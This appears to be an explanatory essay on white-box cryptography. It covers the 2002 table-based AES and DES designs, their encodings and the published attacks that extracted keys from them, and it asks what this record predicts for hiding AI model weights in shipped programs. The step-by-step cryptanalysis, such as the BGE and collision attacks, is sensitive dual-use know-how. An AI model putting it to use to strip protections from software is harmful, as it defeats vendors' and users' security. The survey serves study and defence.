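# White-box cryptography's record and what it predicts for hiding model weights in code

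## What it means to hide a secret inside a program

White-box cryptography tries to build a secret key into software so that someone who has the software, and can take it apart at leisure, still cannot get the key out. The key is a short string of bits used by a cipher, a procedure for scrambling data, and anyone who has the key can unscramble whatever the cipher scrambled with it. Most cryptography assumes that the key is kept somewhere safe. Chow, Eisen and two colleagues at Cloakware Corporation in Ottawa dropped that assumption in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). They had in mind the sale of e-books, music and video over the internet, where the decrypting machine belongs to a customer who may have good reason to cheat.

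Developers of AI models now have a similar problem. A trained neural network is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Some customers want the model on their own hardware because their data must stay on the premises or their internet connection is unreliable, but a company that sends them the weights in readable form cannot take them back. A program that ran the model without exposing the weights would avoid this problem. Cryptographers have been hiding keys in software and extracting them since 2002, so their results are a natural basis for predicting whether such a program could keep the weights secret.

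### Black-box, grey-box and white-box attackers

A film service, for example, encrypts a film and sends it to a subscriber's laptop, where a player program decrypts and shows it. The key has to be somewhere in the player. The subscriber has paid to watch the film, and the service wants to stop them from doing anything else with it.

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. An example would be a subscriber who could feed pieces of an encrypted film to the player and see what came out, but could not open the player. Chow and colleagues grade such attackers by how active they are. Some only watch, some choose the inputs, and some choose each input based on earlier outputs. Good ciphers resist all of them. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who tries every key faces 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

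A grey-box attacker has black-box access and also gets partial information that leaks from the machine as it runs. Suppose the film service puts its key in a smart card that slots into a television box. *On White-Box Cryptography* (Joye, 2008) notes that the card's owner can measure its running time, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. The owner can also deliberately disturb the card and study the faulty answers.

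Power consumption alone can be enough to reveal a card's key, as Paul Kocher and co-workers showed in the late 1990s. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The attacker records the card's power use while it processes many known inputs, then guesses a single byte of the key. For each input, the guess predicts one bit of an intermediate value inside the cipher, and the attacker sorts the recordings into two groups according to that bit. If the guess is right, the groups have different average power use, because the chip draws slightly different power when it handles a 1 than when it handles a 0. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is effectively random and the difference between the averages shrinks towards zero. One byte has 256 possible values, so recovering a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128, even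 though the cipher is mathematically as strong as before.

Chow and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone whose own software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the program, and who can watch the program execute with the key inside it and see and change any internal detail. For the film player, any subscriber with a debugger, a common programming tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory, fits this definition. The subscriber can pause an unprotected player at the moment of decryption and read the key. Software can also find keys by scanning memory, because a key looks more random than the data around it. Chow and colleagues conclude that the security of a conventional program falls "essentially to zero" against such an attacker, however good the cipher. Joye adds that every grey-box attack still works on software in the white-box setting, and is easier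 to mount.

The attacker is not always the owner of the machine. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues, 2020) treats mobile payment as one of the two main uses of these techniques, along with protecting films and music. In mobile payment, the phone's owner is honest, and the white-box attacker is malware that tries to spend the owner's money.

### A cipher and a neural network

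Most of this history concerns one cipher, AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected in 2000 after a public competition. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) sets out the whole procedure. The version called AES-128 takes a 16-byte key and a 16-byte block of data, which it arranges in a four-by-four grid, the state. It first combines the state with a round key by XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Ten rounds follow, and a round has four steps:

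- The S-box, a fixed table of 256 entries, replaces each byte of the state with another.
- A byte shuffle slides the rows of the grid sideways by different amounts.
- A column-mixing step multiplies each column by a fixed matrix. The tenth round leaves this step out.
- A key addition combines the state with the next round key, again by XOR.

A published recipe stretches the 16-byte key into the eleven round keys that all this requires.

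The byte shuffle and the column mixing are linear, so applying either one to the XOR of two states gives the XOR of the two separate results. Key addition only XORs in a constant. The S-box is the only nonlinear step, and the cipher's security depends on it. Without it, the ten rounds would collapse into one public matrix plus one unknown constant, and an attacker with a single matching pair of plain and encrypted blocks could solve for the constant and decrypt everything else. The S-box, the mixing matrix, the order of the steps and the recipe for the round keys are all public, so an attacker who opens an AES program already knows what it must compute at every stage and is missing only the 16-byte key.

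A neural network also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the output to the next layer. A two-layer network computes W₂·f(W₁·x), where x is the input, f is the nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. Large language models have other components, but most of their weights are in matrices like these. RAND, a US research organisation, defines weights as all the learnable parameters that training produces. The matrices are what must be hidden here, unlike in AES, where they are public and the secret is a short key.

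Most users of a commercial model reach it through a web page or by sending requests to the company's servers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says these users can submit inputs and receive outputs but cannot directly reach the weights, which a cryptographer would recognise as black-box access. But someone who holds the weights can copy them, run the model on any suitable machine, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples of their choosing.

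Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a rare language or a specialist trade, but it can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing about models whose weights anyone can download, warn that a single copy without safeguards can spread to a large number of users. The original developer cannot see what people do with the model or withdraw it. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the danger there comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Researchers have tried to train models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo that resistance. Keeping the weights out of reach therefore protects against misuse in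 a way that no safeguard within the weights can yet do reliably.

### Stealing the key and stealing the program

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the player can already make it decrypt films, but they argue that hiding the key still limits the scale of the harm. A subscriber who can only keep using one compromised laptop does limited harm, whereas one who recovers the key from the program, which is called key extraction, can post it online. An AES-128 key fits on one line of text and works in any standard AES program on any computer. Joye calls this kind of damage "break once, run everywhere".

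In theory, a single lookup table could provide a perfect defence against key extraction. A lookup table lists a function's output for every possible input, and this one would hold the decrypted form of every possible 16-byte block under one key. Someone who read the entire table would learn only which inputs go with which outputs, so a white-box attacker would have no more than black-box access. Chow and colleagues calculated that such a table would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes, far beyond any conceivable storage. Their practical design approximates it with many small tables and secret scramblings, called encodings, between them.

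Suppose a vendor produced a player of ordinary size that revealed no more about its key than the giant table would. The subscriber copies the whole decryption program to a friend's laptop, where it decrypts films just as well because the key is inside it. The film service has lost control of its films without anyone extracting the key. Copying a whole protected program and using it elsewhere in this way is called code lifting. In their 2020 paper, Alpirez Bock and colleagues use the same case to argue that a program that only resists key extraction gives no meaningful security in most applications. This is a harsh judgement on a field that has spent most of its effort on key extraction. But preventing copying is pointless if anyone can read the program's key, and they also regard resistance to key extraction as a condition for any stronger goal.

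Defences against code lifting try to make a copied program useless outside its original system. Chow and colleagues proposed that the program should accept and produce only scrambled data, which another part of the system would scramble and unscramble. Alpirez Bock and colleagues favour hardware-binding, in which the program queries a particular device before each operation and continues only if the reply, which the device computes with its own key, is correct. An eavesdropper on the machine could record a reply and replay it to a stolen copy, so the query depends on the message being processed, which limits each recorded reply to one message. The scheme assumes that the device can keep its key secret, which moves part of the problem out of software.

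A defender may also want to control what the rightful user does on the rightful machine. The film service might want a rental to expire after two days. A bank might want its payment program to process only valid requests, and only after the owner has typed a password. Alpirez Bock and colleagues discuss tying the cipher to such checks, which they call application-binding. But a white-box attacker can intercept the password when the owner types it and then feed it to a copy of the program. The researchers could find no natural way to rule this out, so they gave no formal definition of application-binding. Hiding the key also doesn't stop a subscriber from recording the decrypted film as it comes out of the player.

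A company that ships a model may have these same aims. It may want to stop customers from recovering the weights in a form they can fine-tune, stop them from copying the protected program onto other machines, or control what the model does for paying customers. A product could achieve any one of these aims without the others, so the claim that a program "protects the model" is vague unless the vendor specifies which aim it means.

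### Kerckhoffs's principle and private designs

In an 1883 article on military cryptography, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher system, mostly with the telegraph in mind. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge.

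The principle rests on the fact that any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. The owner can change a 16-byte key in an instant, but a secret design takes months or years to replace, and if it leaks, every copy in use fails at once. AES follows the principle completely, and researchers have been able to attack its full specification since before it became a standard.

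Companies that sell white-box software mostly do not follow it. In the 2019 paper, Alpirez Bock and colleagues observe that vendors keep the details of their designs secret and change a design once somebody breaks it. CryptoExperts, a firm that sells such software, is fairly typical. On its product page it mentions "several levels of algebraic encoding and data-dependency structure hiding" and says that accredited evaluators assess the security, but it does not describe the construction further. Secrecy makes commercial sense because the mathematical attacks in the literature require the attacker to know how the designer built the program. Without a published description, someone has to work that out from the machine code, which takes time and skill. If the secret loses its value quickly, as with the broadcast of a football match, a delay of some weeks may be all the vendor needs. Chow and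 colleagues thought it "safe to conjecture" that no perfect long-term defence exists, and they recommended regular updates.

A white-box design is hard to keep secret because every customer receives a copy of it in the program. It stays private only while reverse engineering is difficult. Secrecy also makes the design's strength harder to judge. If a published design survives for years, that is evidence that it is strong, because capable people had the description and an incentive to break it. A private product with no known break may be strong, but it may also be that nobody competent has examined it, or that somebody broke it and kept quiet. Buyers cannot tell which, and they would have the same problem with a company that shipped hidden weights and declined to explain how it had hidden them.

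The 2019 paper reports that every published scientific proposal for a white-box version of a standard cipher had by then been publicly broken. A customer who wanted to extract the weights from a protected model would have the same powers as the attackers who broke those designs, with the whole program on their own machine for as long as they liked. But they would be looking for billions of numbers that nobody outside the company has seen, rather than a 16-byte key inside a public procedure. Whether what happened to hidden keys predicts what would happen to hidden weights depends on why attackers could extract the keys, and so on how the designs worked.

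## The table-based designs of 2002

The AES program that Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot published in 2002 uses 3,008 small tables instead of one impossibly large one, and together they take up less than a megabyte. A generator program takes a key and a source of random numbers and writes out the tables. The finished program encrypts almost entirely by looking values up in them. The original paper is dense, but *A Tutorial on White-box AES* (Muir, 2013) explains the construction table by table.

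### Folding the key into tables

In AES, every S-box step comes straight after a key addition, and both steps treat each byte of the state separately. For one byte x and the matching byte k of the round key, the two steps together compute

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

where S is the S-box and ⊕ is XOR. The generator knows k, so it can work out T(x) for all 256 values of x and store the answers. Sixteen bytes and ten rounds make 160 such tables. No S-box follows the final key addition, so the generator XORs that round key into the outputs of the last sixteen tables. The key then no longer appears anywhere in the program as such.

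The key byte is still easy to find. The first entry of an ordinary table is T(0) = S(k), and the S-box S is public. If that entry is 7C in hexadecimal, the key byte must be 01, because the S-box replaces 01 with 7C. Chow and colleagues say that this step on its own provides "essentially no security".

The generator next merges the column mixing into the tables. Multiplying a column's four bytes, z₀ to z₃, by the mixing matrix gives an XOR of four parts that each depend on one byte:

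z₀·(2, 1, 1, 3) ⊕ z₁·(3, 2, 1, 1) ⊕ z₂·(1, 3, 2, 1) ⊕ z₃·(1, 1, 3, 2)

The multiplications follow AES's own rules for byte arithmetic. In the nine rounds that mix columns, a table can therefore take one byte x and return its four-byte contribution to the new column. This hides nothing yet, because two of the four output bytes are multiplied by 1 and so equal S(x ⊕ k).

Three XORs combine the four contributions. The design uses tables for these too, although a processor can do each XOR in a single instruction. An XOR table takes two 4-bit values and returns their 4-bit XOR, so a 32-bit XOR needs eight tables, a column needs 24, and the nine rounds need 864. The byte shuffle needs no tables, since the program only has to move bytes.

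### Internal encodings

At this point the program is a working AES made of tables, with no protection at all. The protection comes from encodings, which are secret, reversible relabellings of the values that pass between tables. For a table T, the generator picks a random input encoding f and a random output encoding g, and stores

T′ = g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. T′ takes a scrambled input, undoes the scrambling, does the work of T and scrambles the result. An attacker who opens T′ finds only a list of final outputs, with the three stages fused together. If T feeds into another table R, the generator stores R′ = h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹, and running one after the other gives

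R′ ∘ T′ = (h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹) ∘ (g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹) = h ∘ (R ∘ T) ∘ f⁻¹

The g and g⁻¹ cancel, so the answer is right, but the plain value that T would have passed to R never appears in memory.

The design needs XOR tables because an ordinary XOR instruction would give nonsense on two scrambled values. A table can unscramble both values, XOR them and scramble the result. The XOR tables all do the same job, but each has its own encodings, so the program has to store them separately.

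The XOR tables also limit the encodings. An XOR table needs an entry for every pair of inputs. A table for two 4-bit values has 256 entries and takes up 128 bytes, while one for two full bytes would have 65,536 entries and take up 65,536 bytes. Using full bytes would replace the 864 small tables with 432 large ones and increase their total size from about 110,000 bytes to 28 million. Chow and colleagues therefore kept the inputs at 4 bits. But a table that receives only 4 bits of a value cannot undo an encoding that mixed those bits with others, so nearly every encoding in the program has to work on 4 bits at a time. Each byte gets two separate encodings, one for each half. There are 16!, or about 2.09 × 10^13, possible 4-bit encodings, and almost all are nonlinear.

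### A toy table and local security

A cipher with 2-bit values can show what the encodings achieve. Suppose its public S-box replaces 0, 1, 2, 3 with 1, 3, 0, 2, and the secret key k is 2. Without encodings, the table for S(x ⊕ k) is 0, 2, 1, 3. Only k = 2 makes the first entry 0, so an attacker who sees the table can identify the key immediately.

Now let the generator choose an input encoding f that replaces 0, 1, 2, 3 with 3, 0, 2, 1, and an output encoding g that replaces them with 2, 3, 1, 0. The encoded table becomes 1, 0, 3, 2. An attacker who sees this list can try to explain it with each possible key:

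| Key guess | Inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 after undoing f | After XOR with the key | After S | After g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| 2 (true) | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |

Each of the four keys can produce the list with a suitable input encoding, and every encoding in the second column was equally likely. The attacker doesn't know g either. There are 24 possible choices of g, and each allows exactly one input encoding per key, so the list has 96 explanations, 24 for each key. The attacker therefore can't tell from the list which key was used.

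Undoing f and then XORing with k relabels the inputs. Any other key, paired with a suitable f, gives the same relabelling, so the table alone does not reveal the key. This also holds for the real tables, because XOR with a key byte acts on the two 4-bit halves separately, as the encodings do. Chow, Eisen and colleagues call this property local security in *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, a companion paper on an older cipher. They compare it to the one-time pad, a cipher for which any scrambled message could stand for any original of the same length.

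A real table takes in one byte and outputs four, so it has two 4-bit encodings on its input and eight on its output. Muir notes that, with the input encodings fixed, every choice of output encodings produces a different table. There are therefore at least (16!)^8 possible tables, or about 2^354, compared with 256 without encodings. The set of possible tables is also the same for every key byte, so even unlimited computing power would not extract the key byte from one table.

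The guarantee covers each table alone, but the attacker has all of them. Each table undoes the encoding on the previous table's output, so anything learned about that encoding from one table applies to the other. In the toy example, someone who worked out f and g from the neighbouring tables would know which row of the list was the true one. They would not have to search through 2^354 possibilities, and that figure does not measure how hard it is to analyse several tables together. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, broke the design by analysing tables together, in an attack first presented in 2004.

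### Mixing bijections

A single table can reveal its encodings even if it hides its key. Chow and colleagues found this weakness in a version of their own design that had only the 4-bit encodings, and Muir describes the attack in detail. The attack is similar to solving a newspaper cryptogram by counting letters.

The S-box can be arranged as a 16-by-16 grid, with the first half of the input choosing the row and the second half choosing the column. Among the 16 outputs in the top row, two of the possible values for the first 4 bits appear four times, one appears twice, six appear once and seven never appear. A 4-bit output encoding changes the values but not these counts, and the input encoding and the key only rearrange rows and columns. An attacker can therefore compute the counts for a protected table and match its rows and columns to those of the public S-box. Muir found that when he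 also used the S-box outputs multiplied by 2 and by 3, which the merged tables contain, every row and column had a distinct pattern.

Because that table is locally secure, the match does not reveal its key, but it does reveal the output encodings. The attacker can follow these through the XOR tables to the inputs of the next round. After repeating the count there, the attacker knows the encodings on both sides of a key-dependent table and can read off its key byte.

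To address this, the design scrambles more bits at once with linear maps, which Chow and colleagues call mixing bijections. A random nonlinear scrambling of 32 bits would need a table of more than 4 billion entries. A linear one is a matrix, which the generator can split into strips that handle one byte each and whose outputs are combined by XOR, as it did with the column mixing. The design relies on combining these large linear scramblings with small nonlinear ones.

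In the middle rounds, an 8-bit mixing bijection scrambles each byte before it reaches its key-dependent table, and the table undoes the scrambling. A 32-bit mixing bijection, MB, scrambles the table's output after the column mixing. Removing MB takes a second layer of tables and a second set of XOR tables. This second layer also applies the 8-bit mixing bijections that the next round's tables undo. The mixing bijections roughly double the size of these rounds and increase the number of XOR tables in them from 864 to 1,728.

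### External encodings

The encodings described so far cancel inside the program. At its two ends there are no neighbouring tables to cancel with, so a program that accepted ordinary data would have to leave its first inputs and last outputs unscrambled. Chow and colleagues recommend external encodings, which scramble the whole 16-byte block. If E is AES encryption under the hidden key, the program computes

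E′ = G ∘ E ∘ F⁻¹

where F and G are secret scramblings that have nothing to do with the key. Some other part of the system applies F before the data arrives and undoes G afterwards. In Muir's version for a film player, the program decrypts instead of encrypting. The film server applies F to the encrypted film before sending it, and the viewer software removes G during playback.

Besides hindering code lifting, these encodings help to protect the key, as Chow and colleagues showed by attacking a version without them. Two scrambled bytes are equal only if the plain bytes were equal, so an attacker can detect matching bytes without undoing any encoding. The attacker tries pairs of inputs that differ in all four bytes feeding one column until a pair's outputs agree in three bytes out of four. Such a pair leaves at most 256 candidates for the four key bytes involved. The researchers expected that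 recovering a whole round key would take work equivalent to about 2^13 one-round encryptions, which is trivial, and in AES-128 the first round key is the key itself.

E′ is no longer AES, so it cannot replace the AES in a system that sends and expects standard data unless someone changes the rest of the system to match. Joye adds that the means of applying or removing the scramblings should stay off the machine that runs the program. A film company can manage that at the server end, but the customer's own machine has to produce a watchable picture, so the code that undoes G will normally be there too, where the attacker can study it. Chow and colleagues suggest merging the scramblings into the surrounding software so that there is no clean boundary between them. This forces the attacker to understand more code, but the security argument then depends on ordinary obscurity rather than on anything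 like local security.

### Size and speed

The tables take up 770,048 bytes in total, about a third for the external encodings, and the program makes 3,104 lookups for each 16-byte block. Chow and colleagues compare this with an unprotected table version by AES's inventors, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which needs 4,352 bytes and around 300 operations. The protected program is therefore about 177 times as large and does roughly ten times as many operations. The paper gives no running times, but the slowdown may well be worse than tenfold because the tables are too big for the fastest memory in a typical processor.

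Each program also works for only one key, so changing the key means generating and sending new tables. Chow and colleagues accept that this rules out uses such as secure email, where software picks a new key for every message. They think the design suits key management better. The white-box program would decrypt only a short key, and a fast conventional cipher would use that key to decrypt the film. The slow white-box step would then be a negligible share of the work. If the conventional cipher has no protection of its own, the film's key ends up in readable memory, but the long-lived key that unlocks other films stays in the tables.

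AES suits this treatment because its nonlinear step takes a single byte as input. A table doubles in size with every extra bit of input. Neural networks often store their numbers in 16 bits, so a table for a function of two such numbers would need more than 4 billion entries.

### The DES design and digital rights management

The companion paper applies the same ideas to DES, the US encryption standard that preceded AES. As its title indicates, the design is intended for digital rights management (DRM), software that controls what customers can do with films, music or books they have paid for. Chow and colleagues argue, as in the AES paper, that forcing an attacker to use the installed copy often has some value to the seller.

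DES was harder to protect because each round leaves half the data unchanged, and its S-boxes turn 6 bits into 4, so different inputs can share an output. The argument for local security holds only for reversible tables, since an encoded table that loses information leaks something about its contents. The designers made each table reversible by widening it to 8 bits in and 8 bits out, with four of the input bits carried through to the output. They also added four tables to each round to carry unchanged data, so that the two halves would be hard to tell apart.

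They described a "naked" variant, which takes and returns ordinary DES data, and a recommended one with external encodings. They broke the naked variant themselves, with an attack that found the whole key in under 10 seconds. The attack guesses 6 bits of the key and uses the guess to sort inputs into two groups, as in the power analysis of smart cards, but then checks whether the groups stay separate at an encoded table in the next round. Any overlap rules the guess out. They knew of no attack on the recommended variant but had no proof that it was secure.

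### What the designers claimed

Chow and colleagues conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists. They said they offered no long-term guarantees and aimed for what they called "a usefully dark shade of gray". They compared their programs to smart cards, which researchers regularly break but companies still issue by the million because the added security is worth the modest cost.

The researchers cared less about the number of ways to build a table than about what they called ambiguity, the number of different constructions that would produce exactly the table the attacker is looking at. They had no rigorous way to compute ambiguity, so they extrapolated from smaller tables. The XOR tables were by far the weakest, with an estimated 2^48 constructions each. A 1 GHz processor could try that many in about three days, though the researchers did not see how an attacker would recognise the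 right one. They argued that even if someone found a way, malware doing that much work would be hard to conceal, and the owner of the machine might gain access to only part of a book or film before the next replacement program arrived.

This is a reasonable position for a company selling films. It is weaker for a secret that keeps its value for years, and nothing in either paper supports using the tables to protect one. By the time of the DES paper, commercial products already used the techniques, although not with DES. In the talk *Cryptography in a White-Box World*, Eisen (2008) still listed as open questions what such programs were supposed to defend, for how long, and whether practical white-box cryptography was possible at all.

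## Mathematical attacks on the published designs

Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi presented the BGE attack, named after their initials, in 2004. It recovers the whole AES key from the 2002 tables in about a billion simple steps, which takes a PC minutes. The attacker runs all the tables of one round together instead of trying to decode any single table. Most of the encodings then cancel, and the attacker analyses what is left.

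### The BGE attack

In a middle round of the program, the attacker can set the four scrambled bytes that feed one column to any values and read the four scrambled bytes that come out. Every encoding in between cancels, including the 32-bit mixing bijection, because otherwise the program would give wrong answers. The first output byte is therefore

y₀ = Q₀(2·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ 3·T₁(P₁(x₁)) ⊕ T₂(P₂(x₂)) ⊕ T₃(P₃(x₃)))

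Here each P removes the scrambling from an input byte, each T adds a key byte and applies the S-box, and Q₀ scrambles the result for the next round. Each P and Q combines the 4-bit encodings and the 8-bit mixing bijection on one byte. The other three output bytes have the same form, each with its own Q and a different order of multipliers.

A white-box attacker can pick out one round of a cipher and study it alone. This is a large advantage because a cipher gets its strength from repeating rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of White-Box DES Implementations with Arbitrary External Encodings*, Wyseur, Michiels and colleagues (2007) note that the best attacks on AES-128 at the time reached only seven of its ten rounds.

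**Removing the nonlinear part.** The attacker holds x₁, x₂ and x₃ fixed and lists y₀ for all 256 values of x₀. The fixed bytes contribute only an unknown constant β, so the list describes the function Q₀(2·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ β). Changing x₃ gives a second list, which differs only in having another constant, β′. The attacker then runs the first list backwards and the second one forwards. The key byte, the S-box and the input encoding all cancel, and what remains is

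f(y) = Q₀(Q₀⁻¹(y) ⊕ δ), where δ = β ⊕ β′

The 256 values of x₃ give 256 functions of this kind, one for each δ. The attacker doesn't know which δ belongs to which function, but does know that applying the function for δ and then the one for δ′ has the same effect as applying the one for δ ⊕ δ′. The attacker can therefore pick eight functions that generate all the others, label them 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and label every other function with the XOR of the labels of the functions that compose it. These labels are probably not the true values of δ, but a linear map relates them to the true values.

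Each function maps 0 to f(0) = Q₀(Q₀⁻¹(0) ⊕ δ). Listing these outputs in order of label gives the attacker a table of Q₀ with an unknown affine map (a linear map followed by XOR with a constant) applied to its input. The procedure takes at most 2^24 steps for one encoding, and the attacker repeats it for the other bytes. Because the encoding that leaves one round is the inverse of the one that enters the next, the attacker can use the results to undo the nonlinear scrambling on both sides of a round.

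**Removing the affine part.** Each byte now has only an affine scrambling, made up of an 8-by-8 matrix of bits and a constant. There are about 2^70 of these, too many to try, but the public column-mixing matrix narrows them down. When only x₀ varies, the first two output bytes contain the same unknown value, multiplied by 2 in one and by 1 in the other. An affine map therefore connects the two bytes, and the attacker can find it by solving linear equations with 72 unknowns. Varying x₁ instead gives a second map, in which the multipliers are 3 and 2.

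Let A₀ be the matrix in Q₀. Combining the two maps eliminates the matrix of the second output byte and leaves A₀·M·A₀⁻¹, where M is multiplication by 4/3 in AES's byte arithmetic. If the program has shuffled the bytes, the attacker may not know which multipliers apply. Only 16 values are possible, though, and a standard calculation on the matrix reduces them to at most two. Another set of linear equations then gives A₀, up to multiplication by an unknown byte.

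The attacker then uses the S-box to find the unknown multiplier and an unknown constant, which together have about 2^16 possible combinations. For each guess, the attacker undoes Q₀, applies the inverse of the S-box and checks whether the result is an affine function of x₀. The right guess gives P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀, where k₀ is the key byte. This is affine because P₀ is now affine. The test is reliable because of the nonlinearity that the S-box gives AES, and Billet and colleagues checked by exhaustive search that no wrong guess passes.

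The attacker now has P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀. The same method recovers the previous round's output encoding, whose inverse is P₀, so the attacker can compute P₀(x₀) and XOR it out to get k₀. Repeating this for all 16 positions gives the bytes of a round key, possibly in the wrong order. A second round key resolves the order, because the two must fit AES's key schedule, the published procedure for deriving round keys. The schedule is reversible, so one correctly ordered round key is enough to compute the original AES key.

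Each of a round's 16 output encodings takes up to 2^24 steps, for a total of up to 2^28 per round. The attack covers three consecutive rounds, so it takes up to 3 × 2^28 steps, a little under 2^30. Billet and colleagues programmed the main parts of the attack in C++ and confirmed that they work. External encodings make little difference because the attacker works in the middle of the cipher.

### Faster versions

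In 2012 Ludo Tolhuizen found a much faster way to remove the nonlinear part, taking under 2^19 steps for two rounds. Most of the remaining work was in the search that uses the S-box, so the total fell only to 2^29 steps. *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation* (Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues, 2014) shortened that search. The original test evaluated a candidate function at all 256 inputs to see if it was affine. The new version first checks one equation that every affine function satisfies, which takes four evaluations and rejects nearly all wrong guesses. This reduced the total to 2^22 steps, or about four million.

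They observe that nonlinear encodings now add almost nothing to the attacker's work. This is a serious problem for the 2002 design, which uses XOR tables instead of ordinary XOR instructions mainly to support those encodings.

The same paper describes a second attack, also of 2^22 steps, that starts from collisions. The attacker varies x₀ alone, then x₁ alone, and looks for inputs that give the same y₀. Because Q₀ is reversible, equal scrambled outputs mean equal plain ones, so every match gives a linear equation about the hidden S-box outputs. The four output bytes supply 1,020 equations, which determine 510 unknowns except for one free value that a short search finds. *Another Nail in the Coffin of White-Box AES Implementations* (Lepoint and Rivain, 2013), an earlier account of this attack, reports that it recovers both the key and the external encodings, which were the designers' main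 defence against code lifting.

### Why local security did not help

The proof of local security is correct, but it assumes that a table's input encoding could be anything. In the full program, that encoding has to undo the previous round's output encoding, which the BGE attack recovers from that round's behaviour without knowing any key. Once the input encoding is known, only one key byte is consistent with the table.

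The encodings must cancel for the program to work, so in any design of this kind an attacker can compose tables until only the outermost encodings remain. In the 2002 design, those encodings act on one byte at a time, and a table of 256 entries fully describes a function of one byte.

The method for removing nonlinear encodings does not use the S-box or the key, and Billet and colleagues thought it could work against other ciphers with similar encodings. Later parts of their attack rely on details of AES. The method could also work against a program that hid a neural network's weights behind cancelling encodings, if those encodings were small enough to list. The later parts have no direct counterpart there, because they need a public matrix and a neural network's matrices are the secret.

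### Repairs and further breaks

Designers responded with new schemes, most of them for AES. The dates and attack complexities below come from the survey in the 2019 paper by Alpirez Bock and colleagues and from the papers describing the attacks.

| Design | New idea | Public break | Delay | Steps to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES tables, 2002 | Small tables with cancelling encodings | 2004 | 2 years | 2^30, later 2^22 |
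| Improved DES tables, 2005 | Changes to resist an early fault attack | 2007 | 2 years | 2^14 |
| Perturbed AES, 2006 | Deliberate disturbances in the cipher's algebra | 2010 | 4 years | 2^17 |
| Xiao–Lai AES, 2009 | Linear encodings that span two bytes | 2012 | 3 years | 2^32 |
| Karroumi AES, 2010 | Secretly chosen equivalent forms of AES | 2013 | 3 years | 2^22 |
| Baek–Cheon–Hong AES, 2016 | Two AES computations scrambled together | 2018 | 2 years | 2^31 |
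| Implicit designs, tested on Speck, 2022 | Equations in place of tables | 2023 | 1 year | About n⁶ for n-bit words |

The delays are a poor measure of how strong the designs were, because they include the time before anyone took an interest and because the same few people worked on several of the attacks. Wil Michiels, for example, worked on the 2007 DES attack and on a general attack the next year.

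**DES.** Within months of the original DES design's publication, Jacob, Boneh and Felten extracted the key from its "naked" form, which has no external encodings, by injecting faults. The version with external encodings lasted until 2007, when Wyseur and colleagues broke both it and the improved 2005 design by tracking how small changes spread. The attacker runs the program once, records its internal state, then changes one byte of that state and counts how many tables receive different inputs two rounds later. Flipping a single bit in one half of the DES state affects at most two tables, while most other changes affect more.

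Such counts gradually reveal which tables contain S-boxes, which of DES's eight S-boxes each one holds, and what values go into them. DES sends some bits to two S-boxes, so an attacker who guesses one key bit can derive others from it. The whole attack takes about 2^14 (16,384) steps on average and works with any external encodings.

**Karroumi's dual ciphers.** AES treats bytes as elements of a number system with 256 members, which can be written in many equivalent ways. Each gives a dual cipher, with different tables and constants but the same results after translation. Mohamed Karroumi's design secretly picks one of 61,200 translations for each quarter of a round. Karroumi argued that this raised the number of steps in the BGE attack to 2^93.

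Lepoint and colleagues showed that Karroumi's translation adds no protection. The translation is a reversible relabelling of bytes, and the program already has secret relabellings on both sides of every round. The translation merges into these, leaving an ordinary encoded AES round. Karroumi's programs are therefore the same as those of the 2002 design, and the existing attacks apply without change.

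**Baek, Cheon and Hong's design** scrambles two AES blocks together, with encodings that act on 256 bits, to make general methods for removing encodings impractical. The designers had studied such methods and estimated that an attack would take 2^110 steps. In 2018, Derbez, Fouque and colleagues broke the design in *On Recovering Affine Encodings in White-Box Implementations*, with a general attack that takes about 2^35 steps and a dedicated one that takes about 2^31. Their program for the dedicated attack recovers the key and the external encodings in about 12 seconds on a desktop computer.

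In both cases the designers had analysed their schemes against the attacks they knew of, but Karroumi's security estimate was too high by a factor of about 2^71, and Baek, Cheon and Hong's by about 2^79. A designer's own security estimate is therefore weak evidence in this field, even when a detailed calculation supports it.

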